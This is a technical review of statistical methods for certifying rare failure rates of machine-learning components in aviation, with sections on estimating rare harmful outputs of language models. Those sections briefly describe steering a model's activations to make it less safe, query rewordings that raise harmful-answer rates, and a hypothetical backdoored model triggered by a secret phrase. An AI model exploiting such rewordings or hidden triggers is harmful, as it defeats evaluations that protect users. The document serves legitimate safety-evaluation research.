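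Aircraft manufacturers could avoid the problem by never changing the model, but then they could not correct errors found in service. As a compromise, they could update rarely and introduce each version gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind called confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet first operates for a period in which failure is unlikely, given the existing evidence. Each period without failure then justifies a longer one or a larger fleet. This limits the early risk but doesn't reduce the total experience needed for a strict target.

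Salako and Muhammad also show that the records must contain enough detail. They consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor fails if it overrides a safe plan or allows a dangerous one. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log may not show whether an override was necessary, because no one sees what would have happened without it. Analysts have to simulate the alternative.

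## Simulation and extrapolation to rare failures

A simulator can show what would have happened if a monitor had not overridden the car's plan. It can also create, as often as developers like, conditions that a fleet meets once in a decade. This makes failures easy to collect, but the share of simulated runs that fail is then far higher than the failure probability in operation. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run. Multilevel splitting instead breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps, and extreme value theory extrapolates from the worst results so far to worse ones.

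### Weighting difficult tests

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability density of condition $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ its density in the simulated tests. Developers draw $n$ conditions from $q$ and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_f(x_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x_i)$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. If the tests make a condition 1,000 times as common as it is in operation, each failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of $\hat p$ over many repetitions equals the true failure probability, as long as $q$ gives some probability to every condition in which the system can fail.

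Suppose a landing system fails whenever the aircraft is more than 50 metres to the right of the runway's centreline at a checkpoint. In operation, the sideways offset is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 10 metres, so the failure probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Plain sampling would need about 350 million runs to estimate this with a relative standard error of 10%. If the developers instead draw offsets from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred at 50 metres, half the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by the ratio of its offset's probability density in operation to its density in the simulation. This weight is $e^{12.5-5z}$ at an offset of $z$ standard deviations, or $3.7\times10^{-6}$ at 50 metres and $2.5\times10^{-8}$ at 60 metres. The variance per run, divided by the square of the failure probability, drops from 3.5 million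 to 5.7, so about 570 runs give the same precision as 350 million.

The best possible $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to determine it. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing where all the failures are, so in practice developers search for failures first and then sample around the ones they find.

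### Splitting a failure into stages

Multilevel splitting needs a score $s$ that measures how close a run came to failing. Let failure mean a score of at least $\tau$, and choose intermediate levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, with $L_0 = -\infty$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the formula

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

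In the adaptive version, developers simulate, say, 1,000 runs and set the first level so that the highest-scoring tenth exceed it. They replace the other runs with copies of these survivors. They then vary each copy at random, in a way that preserves the operational distribution, and reject any change that takes the copy back below the level. They repeat this until the level reaches $\tau$, then multiply the shares of runs that survived each round to estimate the probability that a run exceeds $\tau$.

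Seven stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give a failure probability of $10^{-7}$. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the standard error would be about 25% of the estimate. If each copy needs ten random changes, the calculation takes about 60,000 runs, while plain sampling would need 160 million for the same error. In practice the copies remain somewhat alike, which increases the error. The method is also hard to apply when a test shows only whether the system failed, because the developers can't tell which successful runs came closest to failing.

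### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory describes the highest values in a large sample. Under fairly general conditions, they approximately follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values. Analysts can fit one of these families to the highest observed values and use it to predict how often even higher values will occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to harmful answers from language models. Each query has some probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, which they convert to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They assume that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type, one of the three families. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

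$$\log(1/n) \approx a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The method fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a test and extends the line to larger $n$. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third when $n$ grows tenfold, and extending the line assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. One query in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would have a probability above about 1.7%.

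### A runway detector in a flight simulator

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues combined importance sampling with a systematic search for failures. They tested a neural network on images from the flight simulator X-Plane and counted a failure whenever it did not detect the runway. They varied the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). Their operating model, the assumed distribution of these quantities in service, had angles clustered around 3 degrees and made short distances more likely than long ones.

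To save simulator runs, they fitted a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts whether the network will fail at a given angle and distance. They used a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points tend to have similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. In each round, they ran the simulator at three new points and refitted the surrogate:

- one point where the surrogate was most uncertain;
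- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, with likely conditions favored.

The first two choices also favored likely conditions, though less and less as the search went on. After 333 rounds, or 999 simulator runs, they applied the surrogate to a grid of 250,000 points and added up the operational probability of those where it predicted a failure:

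$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i \pi(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i \pi(x_i)},$$

where $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise. The network had failed in 571 of the 999 runs, and the estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$. The estimate had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs.

With six failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound would still put the failure probability in the simulator below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the failure region. The surrogate's estimate is more precise but has no such guarantee. On three artificial problems with known answers, the full method had errors of 0.1% to 0.7%. Fitting the same surrogate to random or evenly spaced points gave errors of 0.3% to 58%.

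Durand and colleagues used the method in a certification argument for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their certification test set had 3,488 real images from nine flights, which included far too few approaches to test their limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach directly. To illustrate what an applicant could do after missing the limit, they deliberately stopped the search after 33 rounds and reported an estimate of $5.8\times10^{-3}$, which is 58 times the limit. The applicant could use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. It could also improve the model, but the certification team should tell the developers only the general features of the failures, so that they can't train on the test images.

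The two papers report the same estimate despite using different operating models and numbers of rounds. That is odd, because Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends largely on the operating model. The comparison with the limit is also questionable. Each sample is one angle and one distance, so the estimate is the share of moments at which the detector misses the runway. But a landing aircraft passes through a range of distances, so if the failures are mostly at long range, the share of approaches with at least one failure could be much higher than 0.58%.

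Both papers describe the method as a supplement to the aircraft's FAA certification process, which was then under way. In June 2024 Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, acquired Xwing's autonomy division.

### Rare outputs of language models

Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries before the models answer billions, so testing can miss rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem in which the true probabilities can be measured. They fed random sequences of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and studied how often a given token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to identify tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536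 model runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Two methods used importance sampling, favoring inputs that raised the target token's score. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations. One of these split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$. The other fitted a normal distribution. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. Fitting a normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same value for every token.

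Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They scored the raw estimates instead and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to give values that were too high. Their own method, multilevel splitting applied to the activations, was less biased but less consistent from token to token. Depending on the method and setting, the spread of errors between tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The "true" values were also uncertain. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic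 evidence, not safety certification.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. One model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per query, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful answer. To avoid sampling so many answers, they altered the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled from this version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They could then estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from about 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

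They also found that rewording a query without changing its meaning could alter the probability enormously. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to $1.5\times10^{-3}$. The lower figure is uncertain because they checked their method against 10,000 ordinary answers per query, too few to confirm a probability that small. Still, a low estimate for one wording is clearly little evidence about other wordings.

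Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate approximately how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, they estimated probabilities near $2\times10^{-6}$, a hundredth of what those samples could detect, with errors under 30%. So far the method works well only for untrained networks with random weights, and the inputs must follow a known distribution.

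Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries asking how to make it, and for each query they computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of only the highest ten.

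| Quantity forecast | Average error of the tail fit, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit predicted the highest probability to within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same cases, the other 28% of forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. They may be accurate enough to decide which risks to investigate before a release, but showing that a system meets a target failure rate requires far more accuracy.

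### Failures outside the search

An importance-sampling estimate leaves out every failure that the tests don't reach. Suppose the landing system in the earlier example also fails when the aircraft is more than 45 metres to the left. The true failure probability is then $3.7\times10^{-6}$, 13 times the original value. But tests centred 50 metres to the right will practically never produce such an offset, so the developers will still calculate $2.9\times10^{-7}$, with an apparent standard error of 10%. The method remains unbiased in theory only because a failure on the left, if a test ever produced one, would get a weight of about $10^{15}$.

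The usual remedy is to devote part of the search to unexplored conditions. Moss and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. With 90 runs, their full method had an average error of 3.6%. Without the exploration step, the error was between 22% and 94%, depending on which other steps they kept.

Exploration works well with two variables, but 999 runs can't cover many more variables. Spread evenly, they test about 32 values of each variable when there are two variables, but only two values of each when there are ten. Even with two variables, small failure regions can lie between the tested points. Under the operating model of Moss and colleagues, a region 0.0125 degrees high and 23 metres long, near the runway and the usual approach angle, would have a probability of about $10^{-4}$. A region with a probability of $10^{-7}$ could be 30 times smaller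 in each direction. The surrogate rules out such regions only by assuming that failures vary smoothly with angle and distance.

For some systems, no feasible search would find an input that causes a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A search could fail in the same way on a language model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations, even though importance sampling did better in their tests.

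### Assumptions about the tail

A tail fit can cover unseen failures only if the pattern in the data continues beyond it. The log-normal and Gumbel fits both looked reasonable for the queries that Jones and colleagues had, but for one quantity the fits' average errors differed by a factor of several hundred or more. The test data alone would not have shown the size of this difference.

Their largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 500,000, a factor of 5,000. Going from 30,000 error-free approaches to a claim of $10^{-9}$ per approach would require a factor of more than 30,000. It would also require the rarest failures to have the same cause as the common errors. A tail fit could describe a landing system's position error if the error grows gradually as visibility gets worse, but it could not predict how often the system mistakes a taxiway for the runway, because ordinary position errors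 don't lead up to that mistake.

Importance sampling similarly depends on the tail of the operating model. If the standard deviation of the sideways offset is 11 metres instead of 10, the probability of exceeding 50 metres is almost ten times as high. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the operating model from flight data. A few hundred approaches would be enough to estimate the standard deviation fairly well, but not to show that offsets follow a normal distribution out to five standard deviations.

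### Comparing the simulator with real flights

A perfect estimate for the simulator may still be wrong for the aircraft. Simulated images may lack glare, dirt on the lens or worn runway markings, and the network may respond to artificial textures that real images don't have. Moss and colleagues propose to fly a representative selection of the simulated points and compare the results. This would reveal large differences, but only at points that are safe to fly.

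Paired tests can also give a bound on the gap. Suppose the developers draw conditions at random from actual operation, and record a real image and a simulated one for each. The detector's real failures are either failures in the simulator too or failures that the simulator missed, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \Pr(\text{fails on the real image but not on the simulated one}).$$

The last term is also a failure probability, so showing with 95% confidence that it is below $10^{-7}$ takes 30 million independent pairs without such a failure. Testing the detector on real images alone would take just as many images.

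Combining the two kinds of data reduces the number of flights needed at modest targets. The developers can estimate $p_{\text{sim}}$ from a large number of simulated runs and use the pairs to estimate the average difference between real and simulated results. The variance of this correction depends on how often the two results disagree, not on how often the detector fails. If the detector fails on one real image in 1,000 and the results disagree on one in 10,000, the developers need about a tenth as many real images as they would without simulation to get the same precision. At a failure probability of $10^{-7}$, a few thousand pairs would almost certainly show no disagreement, and the developers would have to assume that the simulator is accurate.

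## From a system target to a requirement on the model

The per-prediction limits between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-14}$ assume that one wrong output is enough to cause the failure condition. In many designs it takes several, so each output may be wrong much more often, provided that the errors don't occur together.

Pai calculates how often an aircraft emergency braking system may miss a "no entry" sign, which its camera looks for while the aircraft taxis. The calculation covers only the warning to the pilots, not the automatic braking. Pilots are supposed to see the signs anyway, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Following an earlier safety assessment, Pai allots $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs and halves this because an average flight passes two signs. The system may therefore fail to report a sign in at most $2\times10^{-4}$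 of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

### Twelve images of each sign

At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. The camera has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 of those metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. It covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for twelve images at about ten a second.

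The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, so it takes seven misses to lose the warning. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the chance of losing the warning is

$$\Pr(\text{7 or more misses}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This equals $2\times10^{-4}$ when $p$ is 0.124. The network can therefore miss about one image in eight and still meet the target, which is 620 times the miss rate allowed if each decision were based on a single image. By the same formula, a network that misses one image in 50 would meet even a target of $10^{-9}$ per sign.

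The tolerable miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. Requiring only five detections would raise it to about 0.17, and requiring seven would lower it to about 0.08. A more lenient rule also lets more false alarms through. Pai considers only taxi operations in which a sign is present, and acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in the test. That is 0.024 below the tolerable rate, and Pai takes half of the difference, 0.012, as the allowance for sampling error. With $\delta = 0.001$, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

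$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\log 2000}{2\times0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393.$$

A network that passes has a true miss rate of at most 0.112 with 99.9% confidence, if the samples are independent and representative.

Because neighbouring frames are so alike, the 26,393 independent images would have to come from about as many separate encounters with signs. Developers could instead test the whole system and count the signs it fails to report. To show that it meets the target, they would need 15,000 encounters without a failure for 95% confidence, or 35,000 for 99.9%. At this mild target, the per-image requirement hardly reduces the amount of testing, at least with Hoeffding's inequality. It would reduce testing far more for a target of $10^{-9}$, but only if the twelve images are independent.

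### When the misses come together

The twelve images show the same sign in the same weather within little more than a second. If snow covers the sign, the network will probably miss it in all twelve. If this happens in more than one encounter in 5,000, the system fails to meet its target however well the network does on other signs. The per-image test would hardly detect the problem, because misses at that rate add only 0.0002 to the average miss rate.

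Milder dependence also matters. Suppose each encounter has its own miss rate, higher in poor light than in good light, and the images within an encounter are independent given that rate. In the table, these rates follow a beta distribution with an average of 0.1, so every network meets Pai's per-image requirement.

| Correlation between misses in one encounter | Probability of an unreported sign | Share of the target |
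|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | $8.1\times10^{-3}$ | 41 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up almost the whole margin, and successive video frames are surely more alike than that.

Pai acknowledges that the images are "not independent" and defends the assumption in two ways. One argument is that random errors lie between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong. Requirements derived from random errors would then meet the target by construction. This argument is weak because a real network can fall between random errors and the worst case, as in the lower rows of the table.

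The other argument is that the model of independent images serves only to set requirements. Engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, dependent image sequences, and one of the requirements is the limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. Pai states that they cannot use the binomial model for this verification. Separating the two steps is sound, but verification then needs the direct test with its 15,000 encounters again. The figure of 0.124 mainly helps developers judge early whether a network is anywhere near good enough.

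Classifying a missing warning as a minor condition also assumes that whether the pilots miss the sign is independent of whether the camera does. A missing warning is harmless as long as the pilots see the sign, but snow that hides the sign from the camera also hides it from them.

### A second channel and the common-cause term

Designers can also add a second channel, such as another network or another kind of sensor, so that harm requires both to fail. If the channels fail independently, each with probability $3.2\times10^{-5}$, together they would meet a limit of $10^{-9}$. Developers could establish each channel's rate at 95% confidence with 95,000 failure-free tests, instead of the 3 billion they would need to test the combined system directly.

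If the failures are not independent, the product rule needs another term. For two channels with the same failure probability $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their failures,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The second term represents common causes, and it exceeds the first when $\rho$ is larger than about $p$. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the probability that both channels fail to $3.2\times10^{-7}$, more than 300 times the limit.

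Having separate teams develop the channels does not make $\rho$ zero. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Imagine all the programs that a development process might produce, and let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that one of them, picked at random, fails on input $x$. Two programs picked separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs, this gives

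$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In a small made-up example, a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair with probability 0.0037, whereas the product rule would give 0.000034. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ for a pair from $10^{-3}$ for each program, and must measure the pair.

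In a later model by Littlewood and Miller, two channels developed by different methods each have their own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, and the channels then fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Fog, for example, is hard for a camera but makes little difference to a satellite receiver. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor, although the developers would still have to show that no other condition disables both.

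### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each student wrote one program without discussing it with the others. The programs use radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main trial on a million random inputs.

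Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer's precision is limited. Programs from the two universities shared faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

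They caution that they studied one small problem and that their result doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Some proponents of writing multiple versions attacked the experiment anyway. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs, though some groups did considerably worse than some single programs.

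Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages from five coding agents running various models. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Changing the programming language helped little. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures occurred because many programs drew the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

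Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been below one. More than half of the 387 also comes from a single bad program with 10,469 failures. Voting protects well against one such program because any two better ones can outvote it, but it gives little protection against a mistake that most versions share.

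Aircraft makers have treated the technique with similar caution. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family but certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps prevent mistakes in the requirements.

### Networks trained separately

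Neural networks that do the same task also tend to make errors on the same inputs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested five object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n got at least one object wrong in 31% of the images. YOLOv8n and a detector of a different design both made errors on 29% of the images, compared with about 12% if their errors were independent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.74 between the two detectors' errors. All five detectors made errors on the same 23% of the images.

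The results are better when errors are counted by object instead of by whole image. The share of objects that every detector got wrong fell from 19% with one detector to 4% with five. The choice of detectors also matters. Two versions of YOLO shared errors on 16% of objects, compared with 7% for two detectors with less similar designs. Nagao and Machida also tested YOLOv8n with five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, but this reduced the share of images with errors in every view only from 31% to 26%.

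Language models show the same pattern. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five of them 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the sets of problems they solved. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

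*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on judging whether a claim is true. Depending on the type of probe, errors were positively correlated in 89% or 100% of 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' own answers, so the probes did not provide more independent evidence.

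With a correlation of 0.4, two networks that each fail on one input in 10,000 would both fail on about 4 in 100,000. The product rule, which assumes independent failures, gives one in 100 million. Adding the second network would reduce the failure probability by 60%, which is useful, but a strict target requires a reduction of several orders of magnitude.

These correlations come from tasks on which models often err. They might be lower for rare errors, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence against this. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 42% in another, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Settling the question for an aircraft system would require measuring joint failures at the target rate, which takes as many tests as Butler and Finelli's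 argument about redundant software implies.

### Checking every input

If a network has few enough possible inputs, developers can check them all instead of relying on probabilities. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) does this for collision avoidance. It uses HCAS and VCAS, simplified versions of ACAS X, which tells pilots how to turn or climb to avoid another aircraft. Engineers compute the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. For ACAS X, even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A small network that imitates the table needs far less memory, but it gets some of the entries wrong.

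Christensen and colleagues therefore combine a network with a list of corrections. They train the network on every point of the table's grid and hold out no data, because the network only has to memorize a known function. They then run it on every grid point and store each point where it is wrong, together with the right advice. In flight, the system first checks the list for the current situation and runs the network only if it finds no match.

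| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system makes no errors on the grid, for any input distribution. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that such a check is stronger than the generalization bound that EASA requests, because it leaves no generalization gap to bound.

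The memory saving is less convincing. They compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, which covers many more situations. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would give the same answers in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact list would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, so the network would still save only a little space at this scale.

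The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Real distances and angles fall between them, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point before looking up the advice. HCAS has 41 values for the full circle of directions, an average of nine degrees apart, so the right advice for the nearest point may be wrong for the actual situation. The original tables interpolate between points to reduce this problem. Earlier work on ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, used formal verification to prove agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is good.

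Larger state spaces soon require many more points. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering ACAS Xu's full operating range at a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion points per network. A computer can still check that many, but the list of corrections would grow too.

The method fails for camera images. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions, and for a color image of 512 by 512 pixels the number of versions has almost 1.9 million digits. Replacing each image with the nearest one on a coarse grid would not help, because two almost identical images can differ only in the few pixels that show a distant sign. Camera images also lack a table of correct answers like the one that collision avoidance has for every grid point. Pai notes that the true function a network should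 learn is usually unknown. People have to supply the correct answers for camera images one at a time.

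## What aviation authorities ask for and accept

An authority certifying a landing camera can't check every image the camera might take, so it has to decide what weaker evidence is enough. EASA's published objectives for applicants include providing a generalization bound. EASA has also conceded that the usual bounds are too loose for large networks, and its guidance initially excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels.

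### How bounds entered the guidance

The request for bounds goes back to a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based landing guidance. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the project's March 2020 report contained the first proposed guidelines for keeping machine-learning systems in aircraft safe. The report introduced the term "learning assurance", which relies on evidence about the data, the training and the tests because nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements.

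EASA and Daedalean drew the process as a W. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, working down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. The W inserts a second V for learning, in which developers prepare the data, plan and carry out the training, and verify the trained model before anyone implements it on aircraft hardware. In a second project in 2021, EASA and Daedalean worked out the hardware and software side. (This is the report by Cima and colleagues, which EASA published again with an extra appendix in 2024.)

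The 2020 report also introduced statistical learning theory, the field that produces generalization bounds, into European guidance. It introduced the main objection to these bounds as well, and EASA later cited it for the judgment that bounds for large models are often too large to use.

In the first draft of its Concept Paper, EASA still wrote that "the main challenge lies in providing guarantees" that a model trained on sampled data will perform adequately on unseen operational data (Aviation Today, 2021). Issue 02 followed in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but that the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects.

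### Objective LM-04

EASA's objective on bounds, LM-04, reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA gives the VC formula as an example of how to comply, but concedes that for large models such as neural networks the resulting values are often too large without "an unreasonable amount of training data". It allows that applicants may have sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, EASA in practice accepts a bound computed during testing in place of one computed from the training data. The test bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large separate test set.

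LM-04 does not specify values for the error limit $\varepsilon$ or the confidence parameter $\delta$. An applicant could satisfy its literal wording with a vacuous bound, such as an error rate of at most 100%. A loose bound becomes a problem only when the applicant has to use it in the safety assessment.

Under objective LM-09, applicants measure the trained model's performance on the test set, and under objective LM-14 they use the test set to verify the bounds they gave earlier. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation data. EASA prefers real data, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, and warns that applicants may need a new test set if they revise the model after a disappointing test.

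LM-14 is a weak check if the bound is loose. Suppose a developer claims from the training data that a model errs on at most 8.7% of images, and the model then errs on 10 of 10,000 independent test images. The result agrees with the bound, but the test alone shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.17%. Checking a tight bound takes far more data. Confirming a limit of $10^{-7}$ takes 30 million error-free test images, which would establish the limit even if nobody had computed a bound from the training data. Developers could still use such a bound early on to judge whether a design is promising.

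### From a bound to a failure probability

EASA asks applicants to choose performance metrics that indicate a learned component's reliability, which nobody quantifies for ordinary software. When a system needs a quantitative safety assessment, EASA asks in SA-01-7 that these metrics give a "conservative estimation" of each failure mode's probability.

Under SA-01-8, applicants may estimate the error in operation by adding the generalization gap to the error measured during development. The measure of error has to reflect the hazard. An average overlap between predicted and true boxes, for example, does not reveal how often a detector misses the runway. EASA suggests the following order of work:

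1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it.
2. List the ways in which the component can fail.
3. Choose metrics, with provisional thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Compute generalization bounds, from the model's complexity or from an evaluation, and add margins to the thresholds to allow for them.
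6. Recalculate the failure probabilities with these margins.
7. Work out how the processing after the model changes them.
8. Find out where the model's errors are unusually high, and restrict its use or change the design accordingly.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

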